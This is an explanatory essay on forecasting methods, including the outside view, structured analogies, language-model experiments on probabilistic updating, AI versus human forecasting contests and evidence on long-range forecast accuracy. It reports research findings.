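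*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* separates the problem of estimating one individual's probability from that of making many predictions at once, and argues that large numbers help. With outcomes for thousands of customers, an insurer can test whether splitting them by age or occupation improves its forecasts, and keep the divisions that do. The paper concedes that purely statistical tools cannot solve the problem for one individual. The same is usually true of an unprecedented project, because there aren't many similar projects on which to test the choice of reference class.

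Forecasters also disagree about how different the cases in a class may be. In the philosophical dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, a character objects to Plato that Kahneman generalised over cases almost as alike as flips of the same coin, while Plato generalises across processes with entirely different mechanisms. Plato replies that this is another special reason for treating one's own case as an exception, a habit that base rates are meant to correct.

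The reply has some force, because people who expect to beat the record can always find a reason. As a general rule, though, it would protect any reference class, however far-fetched, from criticism. A better test is whether the process that produced the old numbers is still at work. As with the pharaohs, what produced a distribution's shape can still be at work when what produced its scale is not.

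### The outside view

The best-known attempt to make borrowing base rates more disciplined comes from Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who distinguished two ways of forecasting a project. The inside view relies on the project's own details, such as its plan and the people involved, while the outside view starts with how similar projects turned out. Kahneman, as quoted in SAS's *For the love of forecasting* (2012), described the resulting base rate as "the anchor for further adjustments", meaning that forecasters start from it and then adjust for the project's details.

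The method mainly corrects optimistic plans. LessWrong's *Outside view* gives the example of Japanese students who expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and actually finished one day before. Collins, in *The outside view*, notes that people underestimate how long a task will take even when they know that most similar tasks have run late. Asking them for that base rate can help in such cases, because the right reference class is obvious.

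Investors can compare a company with many others, which makes their choice harder. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, studied private-equity decisions, in which investors buy stakes in companies that are not traded on a stock exchange. Forming a whole reference class worked better than relying on a few analogies the investor already knew. Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns* retells a similar exercise from David Epstein's book *Range*. Professionals projected returns 50% higher for a deal they were working on than for strikingly similar outside deals. The same people made both projections, so the gap cannot be due to a difference in skill or general optimism.

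There is less evidence for the outside view when the product itself is new. An article in McKinsey Quarterly discusses EMI, which developed the first CT scanner. EMI tried to do everything in house and took about five years to release a scanner. Competitors with similar X-ray technology and larger sales networks then overtook it, and EMI lost money and eventually left the market. According to the article, a reference class would have helped EMI foresee how the market would develop and plan a better strategy. That may be true, but the lesson was chosen in hindsight. At the time, EMI might have compared itself with other inventors, other electronics companies or other newcomers to medicine, and these comparisons could have led to different forecasts.

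### Weighting cases by similarity

A reference class forecast gives every past case in the class equal weight, while an analogy relies on a single case. Lovallo and colleagues also tested a compromise they call similarity-based forecasting, which uses many past cases but gives more weight to those that resemble the new one.

Suppose a studio wants to forecast a new film's earnings from those of three earlier films. The earlier films earned $40 million, $100 million and $300 million, and their similarity to the new film, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying each film's earnings by its similarity gives $36 million, $50 million and $30 million, which add up to $116 million. Dividing by the total similarity of 1.5 gives a forecast of about $77 million. Using only the most similar film would give $40 million, and a plain average of all three would give about $147 million.

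In the test on film revenues, similarity-based forecasts were better than those of regression models, which estimate how much each measurable feature of a film adds to its earnings. Films suit the method because there are thousands of them, their earnings are public, and people have seen enough of them to judge which are alike. A forecaster could apply the same arithmetic to a new technology, but if every past case had a similarity of around 0.1, the forecast would depend heavily on small differences between very rough ratings. Gilovich's coaches show that the wrong features can also influence such ratings.

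### Structured analogies

International disputes and strikes leave fewer records than films do, so experts usually have to rely on a few cases they remember. In *Structured analogies in forecasting*, Green (2004) proposed a procedure for making better use of these cases.

1. The experts list as many similar situations as they can.
2. They rate how similar each one is to the situation they want to forecast.
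3. They match the outcome of each earlier situation to one of the possible outcomes of the new one.
4. An administrator, and not the expert, derives the forecast from this information.

The first step stops experts from settling on whatever comes to mind first, as May complained that policymakers did. The last step makes it harder for them to choose a favourite outcome and then look for a precedent for it.

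Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested how well experts could predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Experts who used their unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Those who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time. The figure rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working with other people made no difference.

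The rise from 32% to 46% is the better measure of the method, since the experts behind the 60% differed from the others in what they knew. They may have done better anyway, or had conflicts for which good precedents were easier to find. Even so, the result suggests that the method is more useful when an expert has lived through a similar conflict, and so knows why it ended as it did, and has a second case to guard against treating the first as typical. Nobody has direct experience of a close precedent for an unprecedented event, so a forecaster could expect accuracy nearer to 46% than 60%, if the method helped at all.

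Role playing can forecast the outcome of a conflict without a precedent. People act out the two sides, and the forecaster sees what they decide. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that a form of role playing reduced forecasting errors by 47%, while structured analogies reduced them by 39% when experts could think of at least two analogies. Role playing copies the process that produces the outcome instead of borrowing a number from the past, but it only works when that process is a negotiation that a few people can act out.

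## Experiments with language models

People come to an experiment with years of unrecorded experience, so it is hard to know where their answers come from. The students who overestimated the pharaohs' reigns may have based their answers on modern monarchs, but nobody could check. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, give researchers more control. Researchers can train a model on one task, then compare it on a different task with a copy that didn't receive that training. They can also ask the same question in 50 wordings without earlier answers affecting later ones. The control is incomplete because a model has usually processed a great deal of text about coins and probability before the experiment starts.

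### Coin flips

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small, openly available models unfinished sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". They compared the probabilities each model gave to "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model favoured heads, some strongly.

This bias probably comes from the text the models were trained on. Some of the models represent "heads" as one token but "tails" as two, because "tails" was too rare in their data to get its own token. If the bias does come from the text, the models' starting estimate reflects how people write about coins, which is a poor guide to how coins land.

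Describing a biased coin did little to correct the models' lean towards heads. When told what percentage of flips come up heads, models trained only to predict text still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%, whatever the stated figure. Versions further trained to follow instructions did better, especially when the figure was 0% or 100%, but they also leaned towards heads.

Showing the models a series of past flips worked better. Three flips were enough to improve their probabilities significantly, though even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's bias. Lejarraga and Hertwig made a similar point about people, who seem to judge probabilities better from experience than from a description.

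The researchers also tested the models on a coin whose bias changes. It lands heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. The rule of succession counts all flips equally, so after 100 flips its estimate of the chance of heads would be about 50%. The models adjusted faster. Gupta and colleagues matched the models' behaviour closely, in some cases almost perfectly, by multiplying the old counts of heads and tails by a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 before adding each new flip. In a long series, the latest flip then accounts for a share of 1 − γ of the estimate. The table gives this share for three models, using the best-fitting values of γ.

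| Model | Trained only to predict text | Also trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 51% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 31% | 9% |

Gupta and colleagues call this a slight discount and conclude that the models' errors come mainly from bad starting points rather than faulty updating. The table supports that conclusion for only some of the models. If the instruction-trained Llama model gave heads a 75% chance, a single tail would lower that to about 35%, which is far too large a drop even for a coin that changes once in 100 flips.

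In a family of models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), size made little difference to the starting bias, and the largest model was often worse at learning from examples. All of these models are far weaker than the best ones of 2026. The method also requires a model's internal probabilities, which the researchers could not get for closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

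### Training on one task and testing on another

A model shown 100 flips learns about one coin, but transfer requires a skill that also works on other problems. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained models in such a skill in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The models' main task was to recommend flights to a simulated customer whose preferences they did not know. In each round, the model saw a few flights, recommended one and then learned which one the customer wanted.

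The right way to use this feedback is the same as with bags of poker chips. Suppose half of all customers care mainly about price and half mainly about time. Those who care mainly about price pick the cheapest flight 90% of the time, and the others pick it 30% of the time. If a customer picks the cheapest flight, the chance that they care mainly about price rises from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%.

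Untrained models improved little after the first round. The researchers then trained some models to imitate a program that did these calculations, and others on the customer's actual choices. Imitating the program worked better, even though its early recommendations were often wrong. This may be because the program's guesses show what a sensible forecaster would guess from little evidence, whereas the customer's choices can depend on preferences that nobody could have known yet.

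The models trained on flights also did better at recommending hotels and products from an online shop. The shop was the harder test because its descriptions of real products were much less tidy than a list of flight times and prices. Still, all three tasks involve choosing from a short list for a customer with stable preferences, with feedback after every round. The models had therefore learned a way of updating that worked on new subjects, but every subject tested had the main features of a chance setting.

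Calibration can also carry over from one set of questions to another. Researchers often train models by rewarding right answers, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-grounded answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models state their confidence and subtracted the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome, from the reward. A model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.21 on average if it always states 70%, but 0.30 if it always states 100%. This training improved calibration on both familiar and new kinds of questions without reducing accuracy. Rewarding only right answers made calibration worse.

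This is a better result than Lichtenstein and Fischhoff got with people. But an average improvement could partly come from a general drop in confidence, which is what Kelly and Mandel found in intelligence analysts. The test questions also had known answers, so a model could learn to recognise when it was likely to have the facts, whereas it can't have learned the answer to a question about the future.

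### Forecasting real events

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested models on events that had not yet happened. The researchers work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters. Their system wrote 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, then filtered them down to 1,499. In late October 2025, AI agents searched the web for evidence on each question, and models used it to forecast events due by the end of December.

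Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 scored 0.149 and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179. About 29% of the events happened, so a forecaster who said 29% every time would have scored 0.29 × 0.71, or about 0.21. All three models beat this baseline, the more capable ones by a wider margin. In a separate test, breaking questions into smaller ones improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132.

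A Brier score depends on how hard the questions are, so comparing models with people requires giving both the same questions. The forecasting website Metaculus does this in a regular contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, which are automated forecasters built on language models. If an event happens, the bots' score for that question is:

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

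For example, if the professionals forecast 60% and the bots 50%, the bots score about −18. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the averages for all six seasons.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
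| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

An average of −20 means that the professionals gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, for example 61% rather than 50%. By summer 2026 that advantage had shrunk to about 0.3%, far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and all 274 together scored −12.08.

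In spring 2026, the bots trailed the professionals by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.5 on questions that asked for a number. These differences are unreliable because the professionals answered only 99 questions, nine of them multiple-choice. Every question resolved within months, so the contest did not test how the bots compare with professionals over longer periods.

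AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes was first, two people were second and third, and bots were fourth and fifth. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems finished the season in the top two places, as AFP reported in October in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won the Cup before. The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, as Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), so luck can easily affect the order of the leaders.

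### Copying the market

Some forecasting tests make it hard to tell whether an AI system is making its own judgement. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably matched superforecasters, people identified by their top accuracy in past tournaments, on the institute's own test. Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the current price. A price of 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar suggests a probability of about 70%, so a system can do well by copying the market price.

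In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any forecaster on ForecastBench had beaten the market price they were shown. By 11 August, the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had scored worse than the price. None had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of comparisons, since with hundreds of forecasters a few will look good by chance. An AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. A tie between superforecasters and an AI system on these questions may therefore show only that both made good use of the price.

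Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that these questions are too ordinary. One asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and another whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment argues that a forecaster can answer such questions from sports databases and climate records, while its clients ask about new risks with little data. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the questions it cites do have obvious reference classes.

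### Questions the contests leave out

FutureSearch's questions were also mostly about familiar kinds of event. Regulation was the largest topic, at 22.5%, followed by American government policy, the economy and international security. Commercial space launches and their regulation made up only 3.9%. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that starting from news articles favours current affairs over science and technology.

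Forecasting habits that work on short, familiar questions may fail on others. Metaculus runs some bots whose instructions say that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This is sensible advice for a question that closes in three months, and about two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring 2026 bot tournament resolved "no". Far more can change over ten years. A bot that gave the status quo the same weight over that period would probably be too confident that a new technology will not arrive, and scoring more three-month questions would not measure that error.

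There is evidence that forecasting skill does not carry over fully even to a slightly different kind of question. An ordinary question might ask whether a party will win an election, while a conditional question might ask how likely a stock market crash would be if that party won. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test that the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected the gap to close gradually as models improve, but thought that AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. The systems tested were older than the ones that won the Cup, so the gap may now be smaller.

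Conditional questions matter for decisions, but they can mislead. A bad economy might cause a party to win and then continue after the election. A crash could then be more likely if the party wins, even though its victory would do no harm. Someone deciding how to vote needs to know what the victory itself would cause, but we can observe only one outcome of each election. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on as many times as they like, then compare the systems' forecasts with how often each outcome occurred.

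## Forecasting tournaments and how far measured skill extends

The superforecasters now used as a benchmark for AI systems earned that name in tournaments that began in 2011. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), an American government agency, wrote the questions, and five research groups competed to forecast the answers. One group, the Good Judgment Project, did so much better than the other four that IARPA stopped funding them after two years. The project's records show how well volunteers can forecast world events a few months ahead. There is much less evidence on whether the same skill extends to forecasts decades ahead or to events with few precedents.

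### How a tournament measures skill

A tournament needs questions with clear answers, such as whether a particular cardinal will be the next pope. IARPA chose questions that mattered to American policy and would usually resolve within a year. It also wanted hard questions, so it avoided events that seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well people judge rare events.

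Forecasters gave a probability to every possible answer and could change their forecasts until the question closed. The project scored each day's forecast with the Brier score, which gives people their best expected score when they state the probabilities they believe. Forecasters who worked alone received the median score of the others on any question they skipped, so they couldn't climb the rankings by answering only the easy ones.

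In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. They took the answer each forecaster considered most likely and compared its stated probability with how often such answers were right. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% confident and 63.3% correct. This gap of about 2 percentage points was smaller than the 9 points that an earlier review of overconfidence research had reported as typical.

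The forecasters did worst when they were most confident. They claimed to be certain in 7.8% of forecasts, and only 84% of these came true. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. Extreme forecasts were least reliable soon after a question opened.

These forecasters used the whole range of probabilities, whereas Ben put every question at 50%. Their more confident answers were usually right more often.

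The project randomly assigned some people to its training module and some to online teams of about 15. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 points, trained people working alone by 2.0, and trained people in teams by 0.7. Training worked mainly by lowering people's confidence, while teamwork made them right more often.

Forecasters in their third year were about as well calibrated as those in their first. People who considered themselves experts on a question were not much more accurate on it than people who didn't.

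Each year the project named its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters. If they had only been lucky, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average the next year. Mellers, Baker and colleagues report in *How generalizable is good judgment?* (2017) that the superforecasters became more accurate instead. Some of the improvement may have come from the elite teams the project put them in, but luck alone would not explain why they stayed ahead.

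### Does 60% mean anything different from 70%?

In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. In their report to President Kennedy, they wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean that the odds were good. Many foreign policy analysts still prefer words to numbers because they think world politics is too complex for precise probabilities. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this view on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project.

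They rounded the forecasts to see whether this made them less accurate. For example, they divided the scale from 0 to 100% into three equal bins, roughly "low", "medium" and "high", and moved every forecast to the middle of its bin. Forecasts of 70% and 95% both became 83.3%. If the difference between them had been meaningless, rounding would not have reduced accuracy, and it might even have improved it by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

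The table shows how much worse the Brier scores became on average.

| Forecasters | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The bottom row looks more dramatic than it is, because a few questions can raise the average a great deal. Suppose a superforecaster gives 98% to an event that happens. The squared gap is 0.0004. With two bins the forecast becomes 75% and the squared gap 0.0625, over 150 times as large, though both are good scores. The superforecasters' median losses were still substantial, at 10%, 55% and 142%.

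Precision also mattered in the middle of the scale, where rounding superforecasters' probabilities between 57% and 71% to seven bins made their scores 7% worse on average. Friedman and colleagues estimated that the average superforecaster could use about 11 bins, each about nine points wide. The study therefore supports distinguishing a superforecaster's 60% from 70%, but not 62% from 63%.

This is good evidence against the idea that numerical probabilities are meaningful only in games of chance. But the average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data how much precision helps in forecasts made several years ahead.

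### Probability puzzles and real forecasts

If forecasting world events uses the same skills as reasoning about chance devices, superforecasters should be good at puzzles about dice and urns. Mellers and colleagues gave five such problems to 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters from the same tournaments and 186 undergraduates.

In one problem, Sue rolls a die. If she rolls a 1, she draws a ball from urn A, which holds two black balls and one white. Otherwise she draws from urn B, which holds one black ball and two white. The ball is black. What is the chance it came from urn A?

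- Urn A and a black ball: 1/6 × 2/3 = 2/18
- Urn B and a black ball: 5/6 × 1/3 = 5/18
- The chance that it was urn A: 2/(2 + 5) = 2/7, or about 29%

The other four problems have the same structure. The table shows how many people came within one percentage point of the right answer.

| Problem | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die and two urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
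| Cookie from one of two jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Breast cancer screening | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Cracks in engine parts | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters did best on every problem, but two-thirds of them got a textbook problem about a die and two urns wrong. Their wrong answers were usually about as far off as other people's. Evidently, someone can be among the best forecasters of world events without being able to solve such a problem.

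The comparison also has weaknesses. The superforecasters may have learned the relevant formula in their teams, which discussed methods, whereas the regular forecasters had worked alone and without training. Only about half of the invited forecasters took part.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since developed a one-hour test of forecasting ability, in work led by Mark Himmelstein. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, the test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy on many kinds of events, or a correlation of about 0.87. Mellers and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.23 between accuracy and a standard intelligence test, or about 5% of the variance. In the newer research, sensitivity to base rates and skill at Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

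Simple probability problems can therefore help to identify good forecasters. Practising them might not make anyone a better forecaster, since both abilities could come from something else, such as a habit of thinking carefully about numbers. The evidence that scores on these problems predict forecasting accuracy also comes from questions that have already been resolved, so it covers only short horizons.

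Researchers can also assess forecasters without waiting for outcomes, by asking them to predict what other forecasters will say. The commentary *The forecasting proficiency test* reports that this works almost as well as scoring forecasts against results. The method would be useful for questions that take decades to resolve, but it relies on the crowd being fairly accurate. On an unprecedented question, it could reward people for predicting a mistaken consensus.

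### Why old predictions make a poor record

People have published long-range predictions for decades, and many of the target dates have passed. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found most of them very hard to learn from.

Many old predictions are too vague to score, like the 1964 prediction about a data storage facility "with wide access". Even precise predictions can be hard to check. One forecast from 1967 was that about 232 million people aged 14 and over would live in the United States by 2000. Researchers found two sources for the true figure, but their numbers differed substantially, and one source counted only people aged 15 and over.

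The old forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can measure their calibration. Words like "likely" don't help, because people use them for very different probabilities.

It is also hard to tell how difficult the predictions were. Anyone can build a good record from easy predictions, such as that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. A fair assessment would compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, but this is seldom possible with the old studies. Many of the forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since nobody had a definite plan to check their predictions.

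Good Judgment Project forecasts avoid most of these problems, but the majority looked only one to six months ahead. Open Philanthropy saw more promise in an older project by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experts gave probabilities for events up to 25 years away.

### Forecasts over 5 to 25 years

The last of those 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues used them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* to compare two schools of thought, which they call Radical Skeptics and Moderate Meliorists. Radical Skeptics believe that small accidents can change the course of history, so long-range forecasting is futile and any success is luck. Moderate Meliorists agree that accuracy declines with time, but expect it to decline more slowly on some subjects than on others.

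Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders, including secessions. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. They left out countries like Iceland, which would have made the nuclear questions too easy.

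The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores with two simple baselines. One always predicts no change. The other always gives the frequency with which changes actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Changes that happened | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
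| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A forecast of 0% has a squared gap of 0 if nothing changes and 1 if something does, so always predicting no change gives a Brier score equal to the share of cases that changed. Over five years, the non-experts scored 0.03 on nuclear weapons, which is close to perfect but worse than the 0.02 that someone with no knowledge of the countries would have scored by forecasting 0% for each one.

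The same strategy would also score well in forecasting a new invention. Suppose a forecaster says every January that a machine has no chance of arriving that year, and it arrives in the 25th year. The average Brier score over those years is 1/25, or 0.04, even though the forecaster missed the one event that mattered.

Over 10 and 25 years, however, both groups beat both baselines, so they must have known something about which countries would change. The nuclear experts knew the most. On average, they gave a 72% probability to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-experts. The border experts gave 37% to the borders that changed and 14% to those that didn't, no better than the non-experts' 41% and 14%.

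Splitting the Brier score into its parts shows that the groups differed mainly in resolution, which measures how well they picked out the changes. Across all three horizons, every group had a calibration score of 0.002 or 0.003, meaning that their confidence closely matched their accuracy. Good calibration was easier to achieve because 65% of all the judgements were 0% and most countries did not change. Expertise improved resolution on nuclear weapons, where the experts achieved 59% of the highest possible resolution and the non-experts 30%, but not on borders, where the figures were 26% and 30%.

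Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons are more predictable than border changes because building them depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political science has fewer firm principles about when borders change. If they are right, a good long-range forecasting record on one subject is weak evidence of skill on another, unless equally stable principles govern both.

The study included only 15 nuclear experts across the two years, and they spent about a minute on each country. All the successful predictions of a new nuclear power concerned India, Pakistan or North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that any predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Their results are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but they don't show that people can generally forecast that far ahead.

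### Adding up risk over time

Long-range forecasts also test whether people can apply a rule from chance settings. If an event has a probability f of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is:

1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century. Adding the yearly chances would give 100%, and averaging them would give 1%.

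Tetlock and colleagues checked whether people's 10- and 25-year forecasts were consistent with their five-year ones. If the risk is constant, someone who gives a 20% chance over five years should give 36% over ten and 67% over 25. The forecasts were closer to this constant-risk formula than to simply adding up the five-year chances, but most people who started at 10% or higher raised their estimates too little for the longer periods. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula.

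This may not always be a mistake. If a country hasn't built a bomb after ten years, it may have decided not to, which would lower the risk in later years. The formula is correct for repeated rolls of a die, but a forecaster has to judge whether a country's decisions resemble them.

### Accuracy by horizon on public websites

Two public forecasting websites offer much more data, though over shorter periods. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, where hobbyists record their forecasts, and the community's combined forecasts on 798 Metaculus questions.

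On PredictionBook, accuracy seemed to improve for predictions further ahead. The average Brier score was 0.162 for predictions less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead, probably because people asked easier questions about the distant future. Moore and colleagues compared forecasts on the same questions and found that accuracy rose as the closing date approached, as expected. On Metaculus, the score worsened from 0.151 for forecasts under a year to 0.169 at the longest horizon, although the mix of questions may have affected this result too.

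Calibration showed a clearer trend. On both sites, events happened less often than people predicted, and the gap grew at longer horizons. Rethink Priorities used half of PredictionBook's data from people with at least 25 predictions to estimate a correction. For forecasts more than five years ahead, it was:

corrected forecast = 0.859 × original forecast − 0.109

This formula turns a 70% forecast into 49%, and the equivalent formula for forecasts under a year turns 70% into 64%. Rethink Priorities treats these formulas as only a rough guide to the direction of the error.

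People may have given plausible-sounding events too high a probability because they ignored how rarely such events happen. Tetlock's forecasters made a similar error on nuclear weapons, where their 25-year forecasts were six points too high on average. But their forecasts on borders were three points too low, and a correction based on PredictionBook would have made those forecasts worse. Correcting a long-range forecast requires knowing how often that kind of event happens, which we don't know for an unprecedented event.

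The number of long-range predictions can also overstate the evidence, because one large event can affect many of them at once. PredictionBook had 1,369 predictions for more than five years ahead, but Rethink Priorities points out that the pandemic probably upset predictions made in 2015 on a wide range of subjects. Errors from a shared cause like this are not independent. The same is true when a forecaster predicts ten inventions that all depend on one breakthrough.

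### Questions unlike the past

A forecast's horizon is different from the novelty of the event it predicts. An eclipse a century away is easy to predict, while a new kind of political crisis may be hard to predict a month ahead. Friedman and colleagues sorted the tournament questions by region and topic, and Rethink Priorities sorted its predictions by horizon, but neither sorted them by how much the events differed from past ones.

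The tournaments included some questions about events without a direct precedent, such as whether Greece would leave the euro. But most such events don't happen within a few months, so forecasters can do well on these questions by favouring the status quo. A better test would have independent judges rate each question's novelty before anyone knew the answer. Researchers could then see whether forecasters still beat the "no change" baseline on the most novel questions. They would need a fair number of novel events that happened, and these are rare.

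Tetlock and colleagues came closest to such a test with a question about nuclear war. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In 1997, the nuclear experts put the chance of one being used in combat at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the non-experts said 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the experts had the better average Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06.

If there had been a nuclear war in the first ten years, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73. Peace was also weak evidence that the risk was low, because even with a 5% chance of war every year, the chance of 25 years without one would have been 28%.

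Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for catastrophes because it penalises forecasters more heavily for dismissing something that then happens. If a war breaks out, forecasts of 1% and 5% have similar Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.90. The larger gap between their logarithmic penalties, 4.6 and 3.0, gives forecasters a stronger reason to take small risks seriously. However, one outcome still can't show which forecast was better.

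The 1997 group also gave forecasts for longer periods, the last ending in 2097. The experts and non-experts nearly agreed on these, at about 30% for 50 years and 40% for a century. Even fully trusting the experts' record would therefore make little difference to the forecast.

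## The dispute over extending a good record to unprecedented questions

Anyone who wants to use Tetlock and colleagues' forecasts for 2097 must decide how much to trust them decades before the outcomes are known. Philosophers, bloggers and professional forecasters disagree about how much a good record on ordinary questions helps with that decision. Much of their disagreement is about questions with no close precedent, such as how a charitable donation will affect the next few centuries or whether AI will cause human extinction.

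### Guesses that beat chance

Suppose a donor is choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, and Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The nets save lives, but saving lives may also change the size of the population, which affects economic growth, politics and technology for centuries. These effects could easily outweigh the measured ones, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

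Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, argues that the donor can still make a guess that is better than nothing, because forecasters regularly do. In December 2017, Lewis gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. He knew almost nothing about the politics of the 27 countries. None scheduled one, so the squared gap between his forecast and the outcome was 0.01. Someone who thought the question too uncertain for a number could not have said whether to bet against a referendum at even odds. By Lewis's estimate, a $100 bet against one at those odds was worth 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 = $80 on average.

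Across all his forecasts, Lewis had a Brier score of about 0.115, and the median forecaster on the same questions scored about 0.16. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, but that is a low standard to beat. If 15% of the events happened, always saying 15% would score about 0.13, which is better than the median forecaster.

Lewis admits that his 10% came mostly from a base rate, and that the donor has none because nobody has recorded how donations turn out over centuries. He replies that forecasters often have to go well beyond their base rates. In early 2019, for example, a forecaster might have asked whether Mick Mulvaney would last the year as President Trump's chief of staff. Records of staff turnover would have given a starting point. But if newspapers reported that Mulvaney's position was insecure, no record would have shown whether to raise the chance of his leaving from 10% to 11% or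 to 67%. Forecasters routinely make such guesses, and doing so tends to improve their accuracy. Lewis concludes that questions about the distant future are harder versions of the same task.

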